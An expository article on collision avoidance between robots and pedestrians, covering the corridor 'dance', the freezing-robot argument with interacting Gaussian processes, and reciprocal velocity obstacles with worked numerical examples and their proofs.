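# Collision avoidance among agents that adapt to each other, and its lessons for multi-agent AI safety

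## Avoiding collisions with others who are also avoiding you

Collision avoidance is the problem of reaching a destination without hitting anything on the way. When the obstacles are stationary, like walls and furniture, the problem is mostly geometry. It changes when the obstacles are agents, meaning anything that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a pedestrian, a robot, a car or a software system. Agents get out of each other's way, so what each agent should do depends on what the others are about to do. Roboticists have worked on this since the late 1990s, when guide robots first drove among museum visitors.

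Two people walking towards each other down a corridor can block each other by both trying to get out of the way. She moves to her right just as he moves to his left, which puts him in front of her again. Both correct to the same side, and this can continue until one of them stops or waves the other past. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) simulates such meetings on a pavement 2.5 metres wide. Each simulated walker has a plan for the next seven seconds and a belief about where the other will go. The belief gives half its weight to the other walking straight on and splits the rest between a pass on the left and a pass on the right, depending on how the other is moving. Each walker's perceived risk depends on both the plan and the belief, and the walker makes a new plan only when that risk exceeds a personal threshold. Walkers take about half a second to notice that the other has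 changed course. Under these assumptions, two equally cautious walkers who start face to face can fall into repeated sidestepping. When Siebinga changed only the walkers' expectations, this happened less often if both expected oncoming people to pass on the same side, and more often if their expectations clashed.

Real walkers do this too, though it is hard to observe. Warren, a researcher interviewed by Euronews (2018), could not reproduce the dance in a laboratory. Honma and colleagues (2015), in *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, reproduced it with 17 pairs of students who did not know each other. When nobody had told the walkers which way to go, they first moved to the wrong side 57 times out of a possible 272. When the experimenter had assigned each of them a side beforehand, this never happened. In the 57 cases, one walker began to move sideways about half a second after the other,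 and towards the same side. The students were stepping to a beat and looking each other in the face, so the rate of one in five is not an estimate for ordinary corridors, and the drop to zero with assigned sides is the more useful result.

When one of the walkers is a robot, it can't glance or wave unless somebody has built that in, and the person has little experience of how such machines respond. The robot also needs a way to choose a side. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) describes head-on trials in which the robot had to form a preference before it could pass. When the person kept walking straight at it, it went left about as often as right. Designers can instead choose the side in advance. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) recounts early hallway work by Pacchierotti and colleagues, who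 proposed that a robot should move over early, towards the side that local custom favours.

### Predicting someone who is predicting you

A mobile robot moves around people by repeating a short process. It measures where nearby people are and how fast they are moving, then predicts where they will be over the next few seconds. Its planner, the software that chooses its movements, uses those predictions to work out a path. The robot drives the first stretch of that path, then measures again and repeats the process. Control engineers call this receding horizon control, and *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) treats it as the standard way to plan when new information keeps arriving. Replanning makes crude predictions tolerable because the next round can correct a mistake before it does much harm.

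The crudest prediction in common use is that each person will keep moving at their current speed and in the same direction. Over a second or two, this is often good enough for someone who hasn't noticed the robot. It goes wrong for someone who is avoiding the robot, because their measured speed and direction are already a response to what the robot did a moment ago, and their next step will respond to what it does now. The software bases the robot's plan on the prediction, but carrying out the plan changes the behaviour it predicted.

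If the robot tries to decide whether to swerve by reasoning about what the woman in the corridor expects, each further step reverses the answer. If she will walk straight on, the robot should swerve. If she expects the robot to go straight, she will swerve, and the robot can keep its course. If she expects the robot to assume that she will go straight, she will do so, counting on the robot to swerve, and it should. Kluge and Prassler had proposed a navigation method that applies this reasoning up to a chosen depth. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha (2008), in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, object that the velocities it chooses flip between odd and even depths and may never converge.

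Many robots use a non-cooperative model, which predicts people's paths as if those paths did not depend on what the robot does, and then plan a route around them. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) gives the example of a robot and a pedestrian who reach a doorway together. The planner treats the person's habitual path as fixed, finds no room beside it and dodges, although the person would probably have left some space.

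The alternative is a cooperative model, in which the others adjust their paths to the robot as the robot adjusts to them. The software then has to predict everyone's movements jointly, including the robot's, which takes a lot of computation. In an example from *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021), seven agents each choose among eight directions at each of twenty time steps, over about three seconds in total. This gives 8<sup>140</sup> joint possibilities, a number with 127 digits. In work the paper cites, drawing a million random combinations from models of the individual agents consistently gave unsafe and inefficient paths.

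Practical methods therefore take shortcuts. The well-known reciprocal velocity obstacle method, for example, assumes that the other agent follows the same rule and makes half of the avoiding movement. Such shortcuts replace the endless regress with an assumption about the other agent, so they are only as reliable as that assumption. Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out that existing methods often assume everyone decides by the same mechanism, while real corridors also contain people who are rushing or looking at their phones.

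### How encounters fail

The most obvious failure is a collision. An everyday example is two waiters running into each other at a blind corner. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) mentions that restaurants teach their staff to avoid this by calling out "corner" before going round one.

A robot freezes when its planner classifies every path through a crowd as unsafe, so it stops or makes needless detours although a person could get through. A nervous driver at a busy roundabout does much the same, waiting for a gap that requires nobody to slow down while bolder drivers ease their way in. The detours can be hazardous, even though they look safer. In Trautman's trials in a university dining hall, a robot that did not anticipate any cooperation swung so far out of people's way that it hit a wall. Trautman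 also argues that even perfect prediction of each person's path would not prevent freezing in a dense enough crowd. Mavrogiannis and colleagues note that even one person nearby can make a robot stop without reason or swerve too far.

Two further failures look similar because the agents keep changing course in both. In oscillation, agents switch back and forth between two velocities because each reacts to the other's last correction. For example, two cyclists meet on a narrow path and both keep right, each swerving far enough to avoid a collision even if the other rode straight on. Each then sees the other swerve, concludes that the original line is free again and steers back to it, which puts them on a collision course once more. Van den Berg and colleagues show that this happens when each agent treats the other as an obstacle that will hold its present velocity, even if both chose compatible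 sides at the start.

In a footnote they distinguish this from the reciprocal dance, in which the two people in the corridor repeatedly step to the same side because they have not settled on which side to pass. The cyclists have already settled on sides and need only correct by less, but the walkers could correct by exactly the right amount and still block each other. A convention such as keeping right would help them. A robot can also start a dance with a person without this symmetry between the agents. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe robots that fail to predict a person's movement and so surprise the person with their own, and the person's reaction then surprises the robot.

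Deadlock is a state in which every agent waits for another and none can proceed. Francis and colleagues observe that four careful drivers can deadlock when they reach a four-way intersection together. Two polite people at a door can do the same. One agent has to go first, and anything that gives otherwise identical agents different roles can settle which one, such as a priority rule, a number, or a random choice. Freezing differs from deadlock in that it needs only one planner and its predictions, but it can lead to something close to deadlock. In a scene from *Walking with Robots* (2026), a cleaning robot halted at an airport gate, and the passengers could not tell whether to wait for it or go.

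### From museum guides to crowds

In May 1997 a team from Bonn, Aachen and Carnegie Mellon University put a guide robot, RHINO, into the Deutsches Museum Bonn for six days. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) reports that RHINO ran for 47 hours, travelled 18.6 kilometres and guided more than 2,000 visitors. It moved at up to 80 centimetres a second, too fast to turn or stop on the spot. It hit obstacles six times, always at low speed and without damage. A software error in locating the robot caused one collision, and hardware failures and gaps in the hand-made map caused the others.

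RHINO had no model of how people move. If someone stood in its way, it slowed down and blew its horn, then looked for a way round them. If it was still blocked after a few seconds, it turned away and took another route. This was enough to cope with visitors who tried to defeat it for fun. Some blocked it for long periods, some tried to push it towards a staircase, and some lined up to look like a wall to its sensors. Burgard and colleagues concluded that the safety of such a robot must not depend on how its users behave.

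A successor, MINERVA, worked at the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in Washington for two weeks in 1998. It covered more than 44 kilometres at speeds of up to 163 centimetres a second (Thrun, Beetz and colleagues, 2000, *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva*).

Both robots treated people as obstacles that do not react. This worked for avoiding collisions, but Mavrogiannis and colleagues report that such robots tend to get in people's way and fall into reciprocal dances. Researchers next tried to represent the uncertainty in their predictions. But the further ahead the robot predicted, the more uncertain each person's position became, until the possible positions covered the whole floor and no path looked free. Better models of individual walkers slowed this growth, and Du Toit and Burdick capped the uncertainty, reasoning that a cap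 is acceptable for a robot that keeps replanning.

In the 2010s, researchers shifted their focus to cooperation. Trautman argued that people get through crowds by making room for one another, and that a robot has to anticipate this to get through too. Others had software learn this cooperation from recordings of pedestrians or, later in the decade, by trial and error in simulation.

Trautman's conclusion is in tension with the one from Bonn. A robot that relies on people to make room does depend on how they behave. One could design the planner to assume cooperation and the brakes to work without it, which may be good enough for a slow robot. But in the dining hall, the planner that assumed no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best of Trautman's cooperative planners.

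### Adapting in seconds and adapting over weeks

RHINO's horn was meant to get people to clear the way, but visitors enjoyed it so much that they stepped in front of the robot again to hear it. No model of a single encounter would include this effect.

Within one encounter, agents adjust their movements to each other over a few seconds, using the rules and expectations they brought with them. Over many encounters, those rules and expectations also change. People learn what a robot does when they block it. Engineers usually make the changes to the robot, by updating its software or retraining it on new data, though some robots learn while operating. MINERVA's designers gave it a face and simulated moods, and had it learn how best to attract people through reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, while visitors were also learning about it.

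Slow adaptation can invalidate what a test of fast adaptation has established. A model fitted to people who have never met the robot describes how people behave in its first week of service, and it is not obvious how their behavior will change after that. Francis and colleagues relay anecdotal reports from a research symposium that people new to robots are less forgiving of robots' errors than robot researchers are, and that the staff who look after deployed robots are the most forgiving. Studies of familiarity with robots suggest the same pattern. But people who tolerate a robot won't necessarily give way to it. Someone who has learned that a robot always stops may be content with it and still walk straight across its path.

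### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof shows what must happen if its assumptions hold. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that two agents will not collide if both follow the proposed rule and pass on the same side, but the theorem does not cover a pedestrian who follows some other rule. Simulation can cover thousands of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage, but the simulated people behave only as programmed. Mavrogiannis and colleagues object that crowd simulators typically make everyone follow the same rule and know the state of all their neighbours.

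Experiments with people can isolate a cause, as Honma and colleagues did by assigning sides, but people following instructions in a laboratory may not walk as they would on the street. Observation in public places captures what people really do, but nobody can rerun an encounter, and recording rare events takes a lot of driving. Francis and colleagues cite a Google deployment that gathered more than 3,000 kilometres of data. Changes over weeks are even harder to observe because someone has to keep watching the same place. Six days in Bonn revealed the game with the horn but were too few to show whether visitors would have tired of it.

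## The freezing robot problem: the mathematical argument

Before 2010, roboticists mostly blamed a robot's freezing on the growing uncertainty of its predictions. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) argued that a planner freezes because it predicts people's paths as if nobody will respond to the robot, and that it would still freeze even if those predictions were perfect. Trautman's doctoral thesis contains the full argument.

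### The expected cost of a path

Suppose a robot shares a floor with n people. Let f<sub>R</sub> be a path that the robot might take over the next T time steps, f<sub>1</sub> to f<sub>n</sub> the paths of the people, and z everything the robot has measured so far. A cost function c assigns a number to each combination of paths: the length of the robot's path, plus penalties for colliding with anyone. The robot doesn't know which paths the people will take, so the planner averages the cost over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability p. The result is the expected cost of the robot's path:

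J(f<sub>R</sub>) = ∫ c(f<sub>R</sub>, f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>n</sub>) p(f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>n</sub> | z) df<sub>1</sub> … df<sub>n</sub>

Each time it replans, the planner searches for the path with the smallest J. Trautman treats this as a workable approximation to the ideal, which is to choose a policy, a rule that fixes the robot's response to every possible sequence of measurements. There are far too many sequences to search.

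The robot's path appears in c but not in p, which is the non-cooperative model in mathematical form.

### Perfect prediction in a corridor

If the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, the crowd has only one possible future. J no longer involves averaging and is just the penalty for a path between n others whose movements are already fixed. Another person can add to the penalty on some of the robot's paths but cannot reduce it on any. The lowest achievable J therefore never falls as people arrive, and since the floor area stays the same, the free space eventually runs out.

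If n people, each 0.5 metres wide, walk towards the robot side by side and evenly spaced in a corridor 4 metres wide, they leave n + 1 gaps, each (4 − 0.5n)/(n + 1) metres wide. The robot needs a gap of 1.0 metre. Two people leave gaps of 1.0 metre, so it fits. Three people leave 0.63 metres and four leave 0.4, which is too narrow even if the robot knows everyone's position to the millimetre.

The people can widen the gaps, though. If the middle two of the four each move 0.3 metres outwards, the gap between them grows to 1.0 metre and the robot gets through. That would leave them only 0.1 metres from their neighbours, but if the outer two also move 0.15 metres towards the walls, all the remaining gaps are 0.25 metres wide. Nobody has to stop walking. A planner that treats the four paths as fixed cannot find this solution because it never considers a future with the wider gap.

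Even spacing is the worst arrangement for the robot, since any other makes at least one gap wider. Three people close together along one wall leave 2.5 metres free. How people are arranged can also hinder the robot in a nearly empty room. In Trautman's example, a group walking shoulder to shoulder forces the robot to go all the way round them, although they would have let it through. In a caption, he asks the reader to imagine a room full of agents that all plan this way, each trying to move along the wall.

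### Why better prediction is not enough

The older explanation was correct that uncertainty grows as a robot predicts further ahead. But this growth can't be the whole cause of freezing, because three people still block the corridor even when the robot predicts their movements perfectly.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Suppose the robot knows each person's position only to within 0.1 metres. With two people in the corridor, the middle gap could be as narrow as 0.8 metres and the side gaps 0.9, so a cautious planner stops. With better prediction, the robot can cope with two evenly spaced people instead of one, but not three. Trautman accepts that limiting uncertainty works in sparse crowds, yet the abstract of the thesis plays uncertainty down almost entirely. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls it "one culprit" and repeats that perfect prediction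 of individuals would not be enough. The 2018 account seems the better one.

In one step of the proof, Trautman claims that the lowest cost can only be higher under uncertainty than under perfect knowledge. This is true on average but not in every case. It holds on average because a robot that knows the future can choose the best path for that future, whereas an uncertain robot has to choose one path for all possible futures. In a single case, the lowest cost can be lower under uncertainty, because a robot that has not foreseen that a gap will close expects a low-cost path that does not exist.

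### Three models of how people respond

The non-cooperative model gives people absolute priority. With four people in the corridor, the planner finds gaps of 0.4 metres and the robot freezes.

At the other extreme, the designer can use a model in which people's paths depend on the robot's, p(f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>n</sub> | z, f<sub>R</sub>), and assume that everyone will give way. The robot then drives at the middle of the row and counts on two people to move. It never freezes, but it plans as if it controlled the crowd, and Trautman calls such a robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous. The problem is the assumption about people, not the conditional form of the model, which could be fitted to real responses and include the man who is looking at his phone and does not move.

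Trautman himself uses a joint distribution over all the paths, p(f<sub>R</sub>, f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>n</sub> | z), which treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and gives neither the robot nor the people priority. In the corridor, the probable outcomes now include some in which the middle two people move outwards while the robot steers for the space between them. The planner picks the most probable outcome, and the robot follows its own path in that outcome.

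### Interacting Gaussian processes

To build the joint distribution, Trautman and Krause start from a separate prediction for each agent and then multiply in a term that penalises closeness. Each separate prediction is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole smooth paths. Recorded tracks of pedestrians determine how much such paths usually bend, and each new measurement narrows the distribution. If the robot knows where someone is heading, the destination can enter the calculation like a measurement from the future, and it narrows the prediction along the entire path. The combined model, interacting Gaussian processes, is:

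p(f<sub>R</sub>, f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>n</sub> | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f<sub>R</sub>, f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>n</sub>) · p(f<sub>R</sub> | z<sub>R</sub>) · p(f<sub>1</sub> | z<sub>1</sub>) ⋯ p(f<sub>n</sub> | z<sub>n</sub>)

Here z<sub>R</sub> and z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>n</sub> are the measurements of each agent, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The interaction potential ψ is a product with one factor for every pair of agents, robot included, at every time step:

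1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

In this factor, d is the distance between the two agents at that moment, h sets how far the repulsion reaches, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. Trautman took h from the closest approach of two pedestrians and kept α between 0.9 and 0.99.

The thesis gives two versions of the factor. The distance is squared in a figure caption, as above, but not in the main formula or in the conference paper *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues. This matters because the unsquared version depends on the unit of length. The values below use α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 metres.

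| Distance between agents | Squared | Unsquared, in metres | Unsquared, in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 m | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 m | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 m | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The squared version is presumably the intended one, and Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, prints the potential that way.

Because the factors multiply, a combination of paths loses more weight the longer it keeps two agents close together. Ten time steps at a distance of 1.0 metre reduce its weight to 24 per cent of the original, and ten at 0.5 metres reduce it to about 0.01 per cent. A single step with two agents in the same place removes 99 per cent of the weight.

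The software cannot solve for the best combination of paths directly, so it samples. It draws a random path for each agent from that agent's own Gaussian process and weights the combination by ψ. From many samples it estimates the most probable combination, and the robot then takes the next step of its path in that combination. Trautman chose sampling because the distribution has several peaks. For example, when two agents meet head-on, passing on the left and passing on the right are equally likely.

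### When someone does not yield

A simplified encounter shows how the formula weighs expected cooperation against observation. A robot and a woman approach each other on the same line, and each can either go straight or move a metre aside. Judging only by how she has walked so far, the robot's prediction gives her a 70 per cent chance of going straight and 30 per cent of moving aside. The robot's own model gives 80 per cent to going straight, which is its shortest route, and 20 per cent to moving aside. Using the squared potential for a single time step, the four outcomes have these weights:

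- Both go straight: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.006
- The robot goes straight and she moves aside: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.21
- The robot moves aside and she goes straight: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.12
- Both move aside, in opposite directions: 0.2 × 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.06

The most probable outcome is that she makes way, so the robot keeps its course. If she walks straight on instead, each new measurement lowers the probability that she will move aside. Once that probability falls below 20 per cent in this example, the most probable outcome is that the robot moves. Trautman describes this as the data taking precedence over the expectation of cooperation, and reports that the robot in the dining hall did steer round people who would not yield.

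The correction has to come in time. Trautman's robot drove at up to 0.3 metres a second and made about ten plans a second. If someone walks towards it at 1 metre a second from 4 metres away, it has about three seconds, or thirty plans, to make the correction. A robot moving at 2 metres a second would have less than half as long and would need more room to stop.

The plan can also rely too heavily on other people yielding. Before the meeting, the predicted chance that the woman would move aside was 30 per cent. In the joint distribution, it rises to 97 per cent if the robot goes straight. The increase comes entirely from the potential, not from anything she did, because the potential makes collisions improbable and therefore yielding probable. The higher figure is right if she has seen the robot and is willing to avoid it, but if she has not noticed it, the chance is still 30 per cent.

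Trautman and colleagues concede that the planning step assumes a correct prediction of people's behaviour, and add that "presumably, this is untrue." A planner could average over all outcomes instead of planning for the most probable one, and mixed-strategy planners consider several responses. In this example, averaging would account for the remaining 3 per cent risk of a collision, but the potential would still have hidden most of the original 70 per cent.

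### How far the proof reaches

Trautman states that the minimum cost grows without bound as the number of people increases. That depends on the cost the planner assigns to a collision. If that cost is infinite, the minimum cost jumps from finite to infinite when the last gap closes. If a collision costs as much as 100 extra metres of driving, the robot can cross the row in the corridor at a cost of its path length plus 100, or plus 200 if it hits two people, whether the row contains four people or seven. Only further rows raise the cost, and a floor of fixed size holds a limited number of them, so the cost stays bounded. A finite collision cost also has a drawback, because the planner would choose to hit someone rather than take a detour of 101 metres.

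The robot can also wait. Standing still adds no path length, so it carries no penalty unless someone walks into the robot or the designer adds one for lost time. If a group is crossing the robot's route and will be gone in ten seconds, the robot can let it pass, although a planner that plans only three seconds ahead will not find the opening. One of the planners in the dining hall handled busy periods only by waiting for the crowd to thin. In the corridor, waiting does not help a non-cooperative planner, because the fixed paths of the row leave no room for the robot to stand either.

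There is also a density at which cooperation stops helping. Six people abreast take up 3 metres and leave exactly the 1.0 metre the robot needs, provided they squeeze up against each other and the walls. Seven leave half a metre in total, and no amount of stepping sideways will let the robot through. A person who needed the same width would be stuck too, so this is a full corridor rather than a case of freezing. Modelling cooperation makes a difference between three people and six. (In the dining hall, too, all the autonomous planners failed consistently above about 0.8 people per square metre.)

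Despite the phrase "without bound", the proof supports only the claim that, above some density, a planner that treats people's paths as fixed will fail in places where a person would get through. It does not show that people will make room for a robot. For evidence that they would, Trautman first relied on video shot from above a doorway in Zurich, in which pedestrians walking abreast parted for someone coming the other way. In ten replayed scenes, each planner received the start and destination of a person who had walked through the crowd. The cooperative planner's paths averaged 370 pixels, the people's own paths 378 and the non-cooperative planner's 403. The potential therefore predicted the room that people made, but they had made it for another person rather than a robot.

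The later paper *Frozone* (2020) presents a different method, which works out where the robot would be likely to freeze and steers it away from there. According to the paper, this reduces freezing but still cannot prevent it altogether unless people cooperate.

People may also need a reason to make room for the robot. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) notes that interacting Gaussian processes should work for agents in motion, but that some situations call for more complex social behaviour. Four people talking in the corridor may not step aside until the robot asks. The paper cites a simulated robot that asks permission to pass between two people who are talking, and a system that clears its path with speech, movement and light touch.

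### Computing a joint plan

Trautman estimates that the number of samples needed to cover the possibilities in a joint distribution grows as 2<sup>2nT</sup> for n people and T time steps. For five people and thirty time steps, that is 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. The dining-hall software drew 10,000 samples from each of 60 Gaussian processes in about a tenth of a second, but those samples cover almost none of those possibilities.

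He proposes choosing among bundles of similar paths instead of individual paths. The most important distinction is whether two agents pass on the left or on the right, and a single Gaussian process can represent the slightly different ways of passing on one side. The number of combinations then grows as 2<sup>n</sup>, which is 32 for five people. The paper offers no exact procedure for finding the best combination, so the software still has to sample bundles.

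Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, change both the potential and the search. They object that a hand-tuned constant such as h assumes everyone is equally willing to make room, whatever each person's movements suggest. They instead compute the repulsion from the predicted paths and the spread around them, with no constant to tune. They search with Newton's method, which improves a candidate solution step by step, starting from several likely combinations. In about 0.2 seconds on a laptop, it finds a solution that no small change would improve, though not necessarily the best one overall.

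Their tests on recorded crowds show that a poor search can cause freezing even when the model allows for cooperation, a case the proof does not cover. On 181 stretches of about 10 metres each, they compared the new search with a version of the same model that drew 100,000 random samples and kept the best. The robot's path was more than 1.25 times as long as the person's in 62 per cent of runs with random sampling, against 1 per cent with the new search. Random sampling also took an average of 2.3 seconds per plan. Random samples seldom include the combinations of paths in which everybody makes a little room, so the robot often took long detours.

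Trautman and Patel's new potential rests on the questionable assumption that the spread of a person's predicted paths measures how willing that person is to change course. A child chasing a ball is hard to predict, but that does not make the child likely to give way. Trautman and Patel acknowledge that their model of flexibility is crude. They also point out that the recorded pedestrians could not respond to the robot, and that they had not yet tried the method in the real world.

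## Reciprocal velocity obstacles: the method and its proofs

Reciprocal velocity obstacles need much less computation than Trautman's planners. Each agent uses only its neighbours' positions and velocities, and makes half of the movement needed to avoid a collision. The calculation is simple enough to prove theorems about, and the proofs show exactly what each agent has to get right about the other.

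### The velocity obstacle and why it oscillates

A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead a robot to collide with another agent if that agent kept its current velocity. Fiorini and Shiller set out the method in *Motion planning in dynamic environments using velocity obstacles* (1998). At each step, the robot picks a velocity outside the velocity obstacles of everything moving nearby, usually the one that takes it most directly to its goal.

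Two disc-shaped robots, A and B, each have a radius of 0.5 metres. Their centres are 10 metres apart, and each is driving straight at the other at 1 metre a second. They will touch in 4.5 seconds, when their centres are 1 metre apart.

To find the velocity obstacle, we shrink A to a point and enlarge B to a radius of 1 metre, the sum of the two radii. The two lines from the point that just touch the enlarged disc form a cone, which opens 5.7 degrees to each side because the sine of that angle is 1/10. If A's velocity relative to B points into this cone, the robots will collide. The cone describes relative velocities, so we add B's velocity to get A's own forbidden velocities, which moves the tip of the cone to v<sub>B</sub>.

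A's relative velocity is 2 metres a second, along the middle of the cone. The smallest change that takes it out of the cone is at right angles to one edge and measures 2 × 1/10 = 0.2 metres a second. A then moves forward at 0.98 metres a second and left at 0.2. If both robots use this method, they oscillate like the two cyclists on the narrow path. Each makes the whole change, so their centres would pass 2 metres apart, twice the distance they need. When they next plan, the other robot's swerve is enough to avoid a collision, so each robot's old velocity is permitted again. Both return to their old velocities and are back on a collision course.

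Van den Berg and colleagues show that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. A's velocity lies in the obstacle that B creates exactly when B's velocity lies in the obstacle that A creates. B chose its new velocity to be safe against A's old one, so A's old velocity must also be safe against B's new one.

### Making half of the change

Their remedy is for each agent to move only halfway from its current velocity to one outside the velocity obstacle. The reciprocal velocity obstacle is the set of new velocities v′<sub>A</sub> that fail this test:

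RVO(v<sub>B</sub>, v<sub>A</sub>) = { v′<sub>A</sub> : 2v′<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>A</sub> ∈ VO(v<sub>B</sub>) }

A candidate velocity for A passes if doubling its change from A's current velocity would put A outside the ordinary velocity obstacle. This is equivalent to keeping the cone's shape but moving its tip to the midpoint between the two agents' velocities.

In the example the two velocities are equal and opposite, so the midpoint is zero. A's velocity is now 1 metre a second from the tip instead of 2, and the way out is half as long. Each robot changes its velocity by 0.1 metres a second, and if both go left, the centres pass 1 metre apart. (The discs would just touch, so a real robot needs some margin.)

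### The three theorems

The first theorem is that two agents avoid a collision if both choose velocities outside each other's reciprocal velocity obstacle and pass on the same side. Suppose A and B pass on the left. The relative velocities that take A past B on the left fill a half-plane, the region on one side of a straight line. A's choice puts 2v′<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub> in that half-plane, and B's choice puts v<sub>A</sub> + v<sub>B</sub> − 2v′<sub>B</sub> there too. The midpoint of any two points in a half-plane is also in it. Here the old velocities cancel, so the midpoint is v′<sub>A</sub> − v′<sub>B</sub>, the new relative velocity. A therefore passes B on the left without a collision.

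The same-side theorem establishes the condition that the first theorem requires. If changing A's velocity by u takes it out of A's forbidden set, changing B's velocity by −u takes it out of B's. So if each agent picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one, they will choose to pass on the same side, without any communication.

When two agents meet head-on, velocities to the left and right are equally close to each agent's current velocity, and the theorem does not determine which side to take. If A goes to its left and B to its right, they move sideways in the same direction at the same speed and remain on a collision course, so both need the same tie-breaking rule.

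Finally, the agents do not oscillate. When A changes its velocity by u and B by −u, the midpoint between their velocities stays the same, and so does the cone. A's old velocity was inside the cone and still is, so A can't return to it until the agents have moved far enough for the geometry to change.

The proofs rest on several conditions, and a different failure follows when each one is missing:

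- **Both agents follow the rule, with shares that add up to one.** If the shares add up to less, the first correction is too small and the agents may collide. If they add up to more, the agents overshoot and can oscillate.
- **They pass on the same side.** Otherwise they fall into a reciprocal dance.
- **They choose at the same moment.** If B plans after A has already swerved, it sees only half of the problem and corrects half of that. The centres would then pass 0.75 metres apart unless someone corrects again.
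- **Each knows the other's position, velocity and shape exactly.** An error can make the swerve too small or send it to the wrong side.
- **Each can adopt its new velocity at once.** A robot that turns slowly can hit something on the way to a safe velocity.
- **A permitted velocity exists.** In a dense crowd the forbidden sets may cover everything, and whatever the agent then does is unproven.

### Unequal shares

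Van den Berg and colleagues also let the agents split the change unequally, with A taking any share α and B taking 1 − α. The tip of the cone is then at (1 − α)v<sub>A</sub> + αv<sub>B</sub>. The proofs still hold because a half-plane contains every point between two of its points, not only the midpoint. In the example, a loaded cart could take a quarter of the change, 0.05 metres a second, and leave the other 0.15 to an empty cart.

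The harder problem is that a robot doesn't know what share the other agent will take. The table shows what happens over the first four plans if the designer assumes the wrong share. It assumes that the robots change velocity instantly, plan at the same moments and barely get closer between plans. In the middle column, both robots assume the same share for themselves, and each needs to reach 0.1 metres a second. In the last column, B never responds, and A needs to reach 0.2 metres a second.

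| Share assumed | Change by each robot, if both respond (m/s) | Change by A, if B does not respond (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05, 0.075, 0.088, 0.094 | 0.05, 0.088, 0.116, 0.137 |
| 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.188 |
| 0.75 | 0.15, 0.075, 0.113, 0.094 | 0.15, 0.188, 0.197, 0.199 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |

A share of 1 is the ordinary velocity obstacle, which is ideal against an agent that never responds but oscillates forever against a copy of itself. Every share between 0 and 1 eventually converges to a collision-free velocity in both columns, but a small share is slow when only A responds, and a large one overshoots when both agents respond.

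When time is limited, overestimating and underestimating another agent's cooperation can both cause a crash. In *AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot estimates the other agent's share of the avoidance as they approach each other, by comparing how much the other has changed its velocity with how much change was necessary. A robot that initially expected a lot of cooperation revised its estimate too late and hit an agent that gave none. A robot that initially expected very little collided with another robot running the same software. Robots that initially expected equal shares avoided both collisions.

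Agents that follow the same rule may not contribute equally either. In *Responsibility and Engagement*, Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) measure an agent's share of the avoidance by how much its changes of velocity reduce the predicted overlap. They simulated pairs of discs that were the same size as those in the example and steered by repulsion from each other. The shares were equal when the discs met head-on, but 44 and 56 per cent when their paths crossed at right angles. When a faster robot overtook a walker, the robot's share was 64 per cent because it was moving and turning faster.

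### When the other agent does not respond

Suppose B is a person looking at a phone. A makes its half of the change, and B does nothing. Their centres would then pass about 0.5 metres apart, but they need to be 1 metre apart, so A's first correction alone would not prevent a collision.

But A plans again. Each time it sees that B is still coming straight on, it makes half of the change still needed. The passing distance grows from 0.5 metres to 0.75, then 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97. At ten plans a second, A makes these five corrections within half a second, while the centres are still about 9 metres apart. The shortfall never reaches zero, but a safety margin of 5 centimetres covers what is left. So on an open floor with early warning, a wrong assumption about B does little harm.

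But the warning may come late. If A keeps its forward speed, it has to move 1 metre sideways before the two are level. From 10 metres away it has five seconds, and a sideways acceleration of about 0.08 m/s² is enough. From 4 metres it has two seconds and needs at least 0.5 m/s². If B steps out from behind a pillar 2 metres away, A has one second and needs at least 2 m/s². A robot that can manage only 1 m/s² would move only half a metre sideways, and braking would not gain it enough time because B keeps walking. Planning more often doesn't help here, because the robot can't accelerate fast enough to carry out the plan.

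Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* that an agent can still collide while changing to a safe velocity. Van den Berg and colleagues had allowed for this by considering only velocities that the agent can reach within one time step, but there may be no permitted velocity among them. More recent methods constrain acceleration itself. *Dynamic Collision Avoidance Using Velocity Obstacle-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds the velocity obstacle into a safety constraint for robots that steer by accelerating, and Gao and colleagues work out directly which accelerations lead to a collision.

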